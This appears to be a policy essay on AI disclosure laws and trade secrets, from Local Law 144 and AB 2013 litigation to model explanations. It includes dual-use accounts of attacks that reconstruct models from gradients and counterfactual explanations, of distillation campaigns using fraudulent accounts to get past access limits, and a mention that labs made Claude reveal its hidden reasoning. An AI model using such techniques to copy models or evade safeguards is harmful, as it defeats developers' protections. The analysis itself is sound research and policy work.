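For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audits from only 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have concluded that the law didn't cover it, or might have ignored the law,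 and an outsider cannot tell which.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers with worse results also had a strong reason not to publish them. An employer that feared a discrimination lawsuit might risk a fine instead, which started at no more than $500, or decide that the law didn't apply to its tool. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

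Enforcement did little to change these incentives. A New York State Comptroller audit released in December 2025 found that the city's consumer protection department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants who don't know that software scored them are unlikely to complain. Those who did call the city's hotline might not have reached the right department, since three-quarters of the auditors' test calls did not. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

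Local Law 144 is therefore strong evidence that a duty to disclose can fail when companies decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks. It provides much less evidence about whether a published audit changes how an employer hires, because so few employers published one.

### When disclosure laws have worked elsewhere

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied disclosure laws in many industries for their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that successful laws set off a cycle in which people use the information to make different choices, and companies notice and change what they do. This usually happens when the information fits into decisions people already make. Diners, for example, can read a hygiene grade in a restaurant window as they decide whether to go in, whereas employees may never open a binder of chemical safety sheets.

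Los Angeles County introduced such grades in 1998. An early study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants became cleaner and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues found that the fall in illness did not hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before grading began, and illness declined afterwards by the same amount in nearby counties without the grades. Even this favourite example is therefore better evidence that disclosure can change restaurants' inspection scores than that it protects diners.

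Disclosure by mortgage lenders is a closer comparison for AI. Since 1990, American lenders have had to report each applicant's race, sex and income and whether they approved the loan. A separate law required regulators to consider a bank's record of serving poorer neighbourhoods when it applied to merge or expand. Few borrowers read the loan data, but community groups used it to challenge mergers, and many banks promised more loans to avoid a delay. Lending to minority borrowers grew in the 1990s, though the strong economy and other policies also contributed.

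Companies can also improve the figures they report without improving their conduct. American factories have reported their releases of listed toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and reported releases fell by nearly half in about a decade. Researchers found that some of this drop came from changes in how factories estimated or classified their waste. One study concluded that doctors became more reluctant to operate on the sickest patients after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for individual heart surgeons. An AI developer could similarly choose easier tests or make looser promises.

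By these standards, Local Law 144 was badly designed. A job applicant who finds an audit on an employer's website still has little choice but to accept the software if she wants the job. SB 53 has a more capable audience, including journalists, researchers and business customers, and some of them read the documents closely in the law's first year. But it has no equivalent of the merger decision, because a company can release a model in California without an official first reviewing its record and approving the release.

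## What does a developer lose by revealing how a model works?

California's SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets in the documents they must publish, because rivals could use some of that information to catch up. How much a developer loses depends on what it reveals and on whether anything besides secrecy would stop a rival from using the information.

### Patents, copyright and secrecy

A bank that invents a better way to score loans can use a patent, copyright or secrecy to try to stop rivals from copying it.

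| | Patent | Copyright | Trade secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An invention that meets legal tests | Code and text as written, but not the method | Valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret |
| Must the owner publish? | Yes | No | No |
| How long it lasts | Usually 20 years from filing | Decades | As long as the secret does |
| Can a rival use the method if it discovers it independently? | No | Yes | Yes |
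| Can a rival use what it learns by taking the product apart? | Not the patented invention | The method, but not the code | Generally yes |

A patent is the strongest of the three, but it tells every rival how the invention works. Wright, a law student, adds that the technology may stop being commercially useful before the patent is granted. Much of an AI company's advantage, including its training data, tuning methods and knowledge of which approaches failed, is not patentable under current American standards. Copyright would stop a rival from copying the bank's code, but not from writing its own program that does the same thing. Trade secrecy, unlike patents and copyright, does not require a human author or inventor, as Law360's *Trade Secrets Emerge As Path For Cos. To Protect AI Works* (2025) points out. This matters to companies that use AI to write code.

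Trade secrecy covers far more, but it is fragile. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, explains that the main international agreement on intellectual property only requires countries to act against people who obtain or use secrets through dishonest commercial practices. A rival breaks such a rule if it pays an engineer to bring the bank's files, but not if it finds the same formula through its own experiments. An owner who sues also has to say what the secret is, which can be difficult when nobody fully understands the model. Villasenor (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*, argues that developers should be able to hold trade secrets in such models, but would need to describe a secret in enough detail before claiming that someone stole it.

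Recent litigation suggests that companies rely on secrecy more than they used to. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) counted more than 1,200 trade-secret cases across all industries in American federal courts in a year, while patent litigation was falling. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the AI cases to weak protection from other laws and fierce competition for engineers. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and training systems. An article from the business group EACCNY calls this the first criminal conviction for stealing AI trade secrets.

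A developer would struggle to prove that a rival used its trade secrets, because the evidence would be inside the rival's own secret systems. A judge dismissed xAI's claims against OpenAI, but Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* observes that xAI would otherwise have had to prove that OpenAI actually used the secrets. A developer that doubts it could prove such a case has more reason to reveal little.

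### How an explanation can give a model away

Suppose the bank's score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

A rival that wants to copy the model has to find 21 numbers, the 20 weights and the starting value b. If it can submit invented applications and see their scores, it can do this with one application and then 20 more, each changing a different input of the first. For example, if raising income by 1,000 euros adds two points, the weight on income is two points per 1,000 euros. Once the rival has every weight, it can work out b from the first score.

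A single explanation can reveal the same information. If the bank tells an applicant her score and exactly how much each input changes it per unit, she has all 20 weights and can calculate b. Shapley values reveal nearly as much. In a weighted sum, each Shapley value is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's input and the reference case's. If she knows the reference case, she can divide by that difference to get the weight, unless the difference is zero. A letter that names the main reasons without numbers reveals much less.

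A model's gradient measures how a small change in each input affects the output. It is the same everywhere in a weighted sum, but in a neural network it varies from case to case. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that a rival can still use gradients to reconstruct a network. A simple network with one hidden layer acts as a different weighted sum in each region of possible inputs. One hidden unit typically switches on or off at the border between two regions, so comparing the gradients on either side reveals that unit's weights, except for their sign. A later step recovers the sign. A rival can find a border by repeatedly halving the distance between two points with different gradients. For a network with h hidden units, the number of gradients needed grows roughly as h log h, regardless of the number of inputs. If the rival has only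 ordinary outputs, the number of outputs needed grows at least as fast as h times the number of inputs.

Milli and colleagues also tried to copy networks that classify images. Their copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 ordinary outputs. Copying the same kind of network on a harder set of photographs took 100 gradients, compared with 10,000 outputs. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients to make them easier for people to read barely hindered copying.

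Counterfactual explanations reveal points close to the line between refusal and approval. For example, the bank reveals one when it says it would have approved an applicant with monthly payments 200 euros lower. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies on pairs of original cases and counterfactuals. After 1,000 queries about census records, a copy agreed with the original model on about 93% of cases. *DualCF* (2022) needed fewer queries because it also requested a counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gave it points on both sides of the line. Offering applicants several different counterfactuals makes it more likely that one will suit them, but it also helps anyone copying the model.

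Later attacks have been more precise. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 13 studies that used explanations to copy models. One used counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees exactly, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method. Another used gradients to copy an image classifier to 81% accuracy, which still took 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a method without gradients. None of the 13 studies copied a large language model, so their results apply more to models that score people or classify images than to chatbots.

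Defences against copying have had mixed results. In one study, slightly distorting the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, adding noise designed to protect privacy removed much of the advantage that counterfactuals gave the attacker. Noise also makes an explanation less exact for the applicant.

A bank that sends each refused applicant one explanation probably reveals little about its model, unless the model is a simple sum and the letter reports the exact effect of each factor. The risk is much greater if the bank runs an online service that explains the results of thousands of invented applications. Withholding explanations would not remove that risk, because attackers can estimate them from the model's ordinary outputs, as Oksuz and colleagues note.

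### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor can learn from a language model without any explanation of how it works. In distillation, a company sends prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model can gain some of the old one's abilities without copying its weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it to a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service. Trade-secret law generally lets people learn from a product they have bought, although using fake accounts may count as dishonest. Developers therefore depend heavily on their terms of service and on technical barriers.

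American developers accused several Chinese companies of distillation in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect training material, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven labs based in China. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers. On 30 September, OpenAI accused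 Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The FBI and two other American agencies made similar allegations on 8 September. China's foreign ministry called them unfounded, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that American companies use distillation too and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, Beijing had already accused American firms of training on Chinese data (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

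Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but the underlying records are private. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips. The American agencies' advisory lends the claims some support. When American officials accused Moonshot in July of distilling its Kimi K3 model, researchers said evidence was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). That was before Anthropic published its September account.

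It is also uncertain how much distillation helps. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects newsletter article responding to the February accusations, considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. It estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but doubts that distillation was crucial, partly because the best models now learn largely from their own attempts at problems, which another model's answers cannot replace. This estimate may be too low for the later campaigns, since the total that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba is about nine times what it had attributed to those two companies. ByteDance reportedly banned distillation in 2023 and accepted slower progress, which suggests that it thought distillation would have helped (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned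 AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

### Why developers hide a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it shows how to work through a problem, not just the result. Anthropic therefore encrypts Claude's full reasoning before sending it to software developers, and some users see a summary instead. Several labs found ways to make Claude reveal the full text anyway. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* reports that the company's newest models also reject encrypted reasoning if someone has changed the conversation that came before it.

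EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports Anthropic's early estimate that its safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. The safeguards also forced some legitimate customers to rewrite their software, and blocked harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Google's Gemini used to show its reasoning, and outside researchers built on it. According to Interconnects, Google probably hid the reasoning for fear of distillation.

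A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out even more of why the model did something than the full reasoning already does. A rival needs a large amount of reasoning to distill a model, but a researcher investigating one failure may need only a few examples. Fear of distillation is therefore a better reason to withhold the reasoning across millions of exchanges than to withhold it from a trusted tester.

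### Which disclosures help a rival most

A developer can estimate its loss from a disclosure by asking how much work the disclosure would save a competitor. The ranking below is a judgement, since these losses are hard to measure.

| Disclosure | What a rival could do with it | Competitive cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overall test results and error rates by group | Compare its own model | Low |
| Data sources and computing power | Approach the same suppliers and estimate the developer's budget | Moderate |
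| Recipes for filtering data | Skip months of experiments on what to keep | High |
| Full reasoning, in bulk | Train its own model on it | High |
| Weights | Run or adapt the model without paying to train it | High |

If the bank publishes the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses in each group, a competing lender learns almost nothing about which inputs to use or how to weigh them. These error rates are also what outsiders most need to judge whether the bank is fair. Similarly, hospitals needed to know how Epic had tested its sepsis model, but they didn't need the formula behind it. Developers can therefore reveal much of the most useful information for checking reliability and fairness while giving competitors little help.

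A developer has more to lose by revealing its filtering recipes or model weights than by revealing error rates. *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy* (Spina Alì and Yu, 2021) sets out the standard argument that companies will invest less in research if competitors can use the results for free. This is a serious concern for a recipe that cost millions to develop, but a weak reason to withhold a table of error rates.

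How much a developer loses by disclosing details also depends on when it discloses them. Spina Alì and Yu note that Google made more than 4,500 changes to its search engine in 2020. They cite frequent changes as one way companies protect their algorithms, but such changes also soon make an old description less useful to a competitor. A developer could therefore lose much less by publishing some details a year late than by publishing them at release.

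### Other reasons for secrecy

Companies also keep secrets for reasons that have little to do with competitors. Wan and colleagues attributed secrecy about training data partly to copyright lawsuits. A list of the books in a training set might help a rival a little, but it would help the books' authors much more if they wanted to sue. A developer that calls the list a trade secret may mainly be trying to avoid those lawsuits.

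A bank may also fear that applicants will game its model, but this fear justifies hiding only the inputs that applicants can change without becoming safer borrowers.

Explanations can also expose personal data. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that uses the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual to guess whether the record was in the training data. On one set of home-equity credit records, it identified about 5% of the people whose records were used while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. On some other datasets it did little better than chance. Researchers have also used a person's Shapley values to reconstruct private details the person had submitted. A bank should therefore protect an applicant's explanation as carefully as her application, but the risk doesn't justify withholding the explanation from her.

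Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details of how safeguards work. When Anthropic began showing users when it had refused a request or sent it to a weaker model, it warned that visible safeguards might be easier to work around, according to WinBuzzer (2026). Anthropic also argues that models distilled from Claude are unlikely to keep Claude's protections against misuse, for example in cyberattacks. This gives the company a reason besides profit to keep Claude's reasoning text secret, although doing so also protects its sales.

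### What developers gain from openness

Disclosure can also win customers, especially business customers such as IBM's. A hospital choosing between two sepsis models might well prefer the one whose developer lets it repeat the tests. Outsiders can find faults and make improvements that the developer would otherwise have to pay for.

Some companies even publish their models' weights. Moonshot released those of Kimi K3 in July 2026, the same month that a shortage of computing power forced it to pause new subscriptions, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Many people were therefore willing to pay Moonshot to run a model that others could soon run themselves. That month 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter in favour of open models. Some of them can profit from such models in other ways. Nvidia sells chips to the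 companies that run them, and Microsoft rents out computing power. A developer that earns most of its money by selling access to its best model has much more to lose by releasing the weights, though it could still publish its error rates with little loss.

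## Can trade secrets justify withholding information about AI?

Trade-secret law mainly protects a company from rivals who obtain its information dishonestly. It was not designed for cases in which a prisoner, teacher or customer needs that information to challenge a decision. Courts in the United States and Europe have decided such cases, and more recently a California court considered whether the public may demand information too.

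### A prison sentence and a secret formula

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the program at the centre of the later dispute over racial bias, rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

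Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the scores because Northpointe kept secret how COMPAS weighed his answers. He relied partly on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court threw out a death sentence because the judge had used a confidential report that the defence had not seen in full.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had a copy of his COMPAS report and could check his criminal record and the answers he had given. Neither he nor the sentencing judge had seen the formula, so the judge, unlike the one in *Gardner*, had no information that the defence lacked. The court also accepted that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

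But the court barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports to warn that Northpointe keeps the program's weights secret, that nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities.

The court's reasoning about accuracy is weak because Loomis could confirm that every answer was correct and still not know whether the program had combined them sensibly. The judge did not know the formula either, but that did not help Loomis check it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. The warnings advise judges to be cautious but include no estimate of how far the scores are likely to be wrong.

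Even with the formula, Loomis would have needed to know how often people in Wisconsin with the same scores reoffended. The state could have studied this without Northpointe's help.

### Scores that teachers could not check

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with a statistical prediction. The software company SAS calculated the ratings with a proprietary program, and a teacher could lose her job over a low rating. The teachers' union sued in 2014.

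The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they had. The union's expert couldn't either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. To correct a known mistake, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of all its teachers, which could have changed everyone else's scores.

In May 2017 Stephen Smith, a federal judge, ruled that the teachers' claim could go to trial. The US Constitution requires governments to give people a fair procedure before taking away certain jobs, and the teachers had no meaningful way to find out whether a typing error or a fault in the code had made their scores wrong. Smith rejected the union's separate argument that the scoring method was too irrational for the district to use at all.

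Smith did not think SAS would have to reveal its program. He wrote that if a public body cannot treat people fairly while relying on a secret formula, the remedy is to overturn its policy and keep the formula secret. It seems sensible to put the burden on the district, which chose the software and could have insisted on a program that teachers could check. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on unverifiable scores. The case never went to trial, so it is a weaker precedent than *Loomis*.

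The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because secrecy is harder to defend when a decision depends more on the secret calculation. The Wisconsin court believed that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score, whereas a score in Houston could be a main reason for ending a teacher's contract.

Both cases were about governments. The constitutional right to a fair procedure doesn't bind a private bank, so the woman whose loan the bank refused would have to rely on a statute. American credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons for the decision, but it doesn't require them to disclose the scoring formula.

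### A contract for ten euros a month

European law gives people a broader right. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least not adequately explaining why it couldn't. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the EU's highest court what the company had to provide.

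In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judges suggested it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

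Handing over an algorithm does not meet this duty, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. The bank could instead tell the refused borrower that she scored 510, needed 550 and would have scored 570 without her late payments. This would explain the refusal better than the full formula would, and reveal much less about how the model works. So the explanation that the law requires often does not include the information that the company most wants to protect. Trade secrets are harder to protect when the model is simple, because an explanation with exact numbers can reveal its weights.

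If a company believes that an adequate explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

A company therefore cannot settle the matter just by calling something a secret. The procedure is still a heavy burden for customers, and few would spend years in court over a €10 phone contract. The EU court also left the Austrian court to decide the case, including which details Dun & Bradstreet had to reveal. Other national courts must follow the EU court's interpretation.

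The GDPR's right is also limited to significant decisions made solely by automated means, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a clerk approve each refusal. The EU court made that harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, which held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

### When the AI Act's right to an explanation applies

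Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right, which covers decisions where a person has the final say. Someone significantly harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, may ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR would usually still govern a fully automated refusal.

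Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so it is unclear when the right takes effect. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so a job applicant could argue that it already applies. But the postponed rules include the definition of high-risk systems, so an employer could reply that no system legally falls into that category yet. The employer's reading seems stronger. Until December 2027, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request where it applies.

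### What California asks developers to publish

People also want information about models that have not been used to make decisions about them. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law covers systems released since January 2022 that are available to Californians, including free ones.

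*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics in California's law. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, describe the kinds of data, estimate the amount and explain how the data serve the system's purpose. They must say whether the data include personal information, aggregate consumer information or material protected by intellectual property, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. The remaining topics are data cleaning, the dates when developers collected and first used the data, and synthetic (artificially generated) data.

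California's AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence. It has no exemption for trade secrets, whereas SB 53 lets companies redact them. AB 2013 also sets no penalty of its own, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

The published summaries are very general. OpenAI's covers its systems together, lists nearly every kind of data a company could have, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. Readers therefore can't tell which sources OpenAI used for a particular model. Sokhansanj describes Anthropic's summary as general too, though less so than OpenAI's.

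xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 and the next day published its own summary, which names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company says that the summary reveals no trade secrets. It fears that the state will find the summary inadequate and demand more, so it asked a federal court to block enforcement while the case continued.

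### Can publication take a company's property?

xAI's first claim rests on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. The clause most obviously applies when a state takes someone's land to build a road. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that it can also protect trade secrets.

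Monsanto had to give regulators research data before it could sell its pesticides. The law on disclosing these data had changed over time, so the Court's ruling depended on when the data were submitted. Between 1972 and 1978 the law promised to keep designated trade secrets confidential, so disclosing them could be a taking of the company's property. From 1978 the law openly allowed some disclosure. A company that submitted data after that had accepted this disclosure as a condition of selling pesticides, so it could not claim a taking.

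If courts apply this reasoning to xAI, it should have a stronger claim for its older models. It released Grok-1 in 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, before California's governor signed AB 2013. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it knew it would soon have to describe their data. Even for the older models, xAI has no promise as specific as the one Monsanto had. It relies on general trade-secret laws, which mostly restrain people who steal or misuse secrets.

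Courts usually judge such claims by three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) applies these factors to AB 2013 and suggests several replies to xAI.

| Factor | xAI's argument | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | Rivals could see which data they lack, obtain them and improve their own models | A general summary probably reveals little of commercial value |
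| Reasonable expectations when investing | It began work in 2023, when state and federal law protected its secrets | States have long required companies to disclose facts about products, and AI regulation was only beginning |
| Character of the government's action | The law mainly helps competitors and gives companies no way to mark information as confidential | Users, researchers and journalists can use the information to find bias, outdated data and privacy problems |

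xAI also makes a bolder argument that would avoid this weighing altogether. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can keep others out, so a law that forces publication destroys the whole property, just as if the state had seized it. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won with this argument about a trade secret. xAI would have to show that the summary itself contains its secrets, and clues to them would not be enough.

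Its best precedent is probably *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to give the state a full list of the additives in each brand and let the state publish it. In that case, too, the state wanted to inform consumers and the companies feared imitation. But California asks only for a summary, and most cigarette makers would have had much less to fear from a summary saying that their products contained tobacco, sugar and flavourings.

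### Why the judge refused to block the law

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal rejected xAI's request for an order blocking California's AI training data law. To get the order at that stage, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry instead of its own practices. In its complaint, xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, but never alleged that its own data were unique, that it had much more or less data than its rivals, or that it cleaned the data in a distinctive way.

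Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, quote the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalized, abstract" pleading. xAI has a partial excuse, since it could not describe a secret in a public document without losing it. But courts can accept evidence under seal, and xAI's motion mentions orders that protected training data in other lawsuits. The ruling therefore leaves room for xAI to win on a stronger claim, and it may still do so if it can show a judge that naming one unusual source would let rivals copy a valuable part of its method.

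### Free speech and vague duties

xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and can protect a right not to speak. The outcome depends largely on which test the courts apply.

| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Judge Bernal |
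| The *Zauderer* test, for factual and uncontroversial commercial statements | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California's supporters |

Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which AI product to use. He found it hard to believe xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. But he had too little evidence to decide whether California was demanding more than it needed to. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but it had to show that it was likely to win.

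xAI's best support comes from *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to a state law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. xAI argues that AB 2013 similarly tries to influence what its models say, because legislators hoped that disclosure would help people identify bias.

In a brief supporting the state, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) reply that the social media law made companies reveal opinions on politically charged subjects. AB 2013 requires facts, such as when a company collected its data, and lets the company choose the wording. They compare the summaries to ingredient labels. The Knight Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supports a relaxed test in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), because the law gives users accurate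 information about a product.

The comparison with labels seems right for most of the twelve topics. It fits less well where a company must explain how its data serve the system's purpose, because a full answer would require judgement about which data matter. Even so, explaining why a company collected medical textbooks is very different from expressing a political opinion.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on its speech claim could threaten disclosure laws beyond those on training data, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A win for xAI on trade secrets would probably do less damage to those laws, because they already make exceptions for trade secrets.

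xAI's last claim is that AB 2013 is too vague. The law doesn't define "dataset" or say how long a high-level summary should be, and its list of topics is explicitly incomplete. Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint, and thought it too early to find the law too vague. The objection about length is better than the one about definitions. When the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

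According to Popular AI, the Ninth Circuit had published no decision by 28 November, and developers still had to comply with the law. In a separate case, the same court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The judges in xAI's case could similarly accept some of the twelve topics and doubt others.

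### Europe's more detailed summary

The EU has tried to settle in advance how much detail developers must disclose about training content. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of that content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Under the Act, the Commission should take account of trade secrets and aim for a summary that is broad in scope but not technically detailed.

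Under the template, developers must give more detail about some sources than others. They must name large public datasets. For data they collected from the web, they must name their crawlers, give the collection dates and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer. But developers only have to say whether they have licensed data from rights holders, not from whom. They report the amount of text in very wide bands, such as a billion to ten trillion tokens, so rivals would learn little from the figure.

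| | California's AB 2013 | The EU's Article 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | Sources or owners, at a high level | A list of the most heavily used domains |
| Amount of data | Number of data points, with ranges allowed | Wide bands for each type of data |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Whether it has licences, without the sellers' names |
| Trade secrets | No exemption | The template limits the detail for sensitive sources |
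| Penalty | None in the law itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A list of domains is more useful than the phrase "public internet data". A newspaper could see whether a developer had taken a large amount of text from its site. An illustrator with a small website would probably learn nothing, because a crawler that visited two million domains would have to list only 200,000 of them. The list also identifies sites rather than individual works, so a novelist could not use it to find out whether a model was trained on her book.

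The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the European market before August 2025, so a missing summary for an older model does not by itself show a violation.

The European rule may also weaken xAI's argument in California. xAI must publish a summary for any newer general-purpose model it offers in the EU, and information published in Europe is no longer secret anywhere. If a Grok summary lists thousands of domains, xAI will find it hard to argue that California destroys a trade secret by asking for its main sources. It could still try to protect details the European template leaves out, such as how it cleans its data.

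### How much can a safe summary tell the public?

The case for secrecy is strongest for unusual sources and methods. In xAI's example, every developer can think of using court websites for legal data, but one may have found a less obvious collection that makes its model better at law. Once it names the collection, rivals can obtain the same data without repeating the search. The company cannot undo the disclosure if a court later decides that the law requiring it was invalid. xAI also argues that consumers learn more from tests of the finished model than from a list of its training data. The evidence on reliability partly supports this, since hospitals discovered the weakness of Epic's sepsis model by testing it.

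However, tests can't show whether a company used a particular writer's work or trained on private records, and their results can be misleading if the questions were in the training data. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, which supports the law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best protection against models that help people make weapons of mass destruction. It adds that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed that data unless the developer discloses something about its training data.

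California's lawyers say that a high-level summary would not require xAI to reveal any trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without any obvious harm, which supports this argument. But if a summary is so general that no competitor can learn from it, the public may not learn much either. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology say that parents care whether a chatbot was trained on datasets known to contain images of child abuse. Parents could check that only if the developer named its datasets instead of describing them as "publicly available data".

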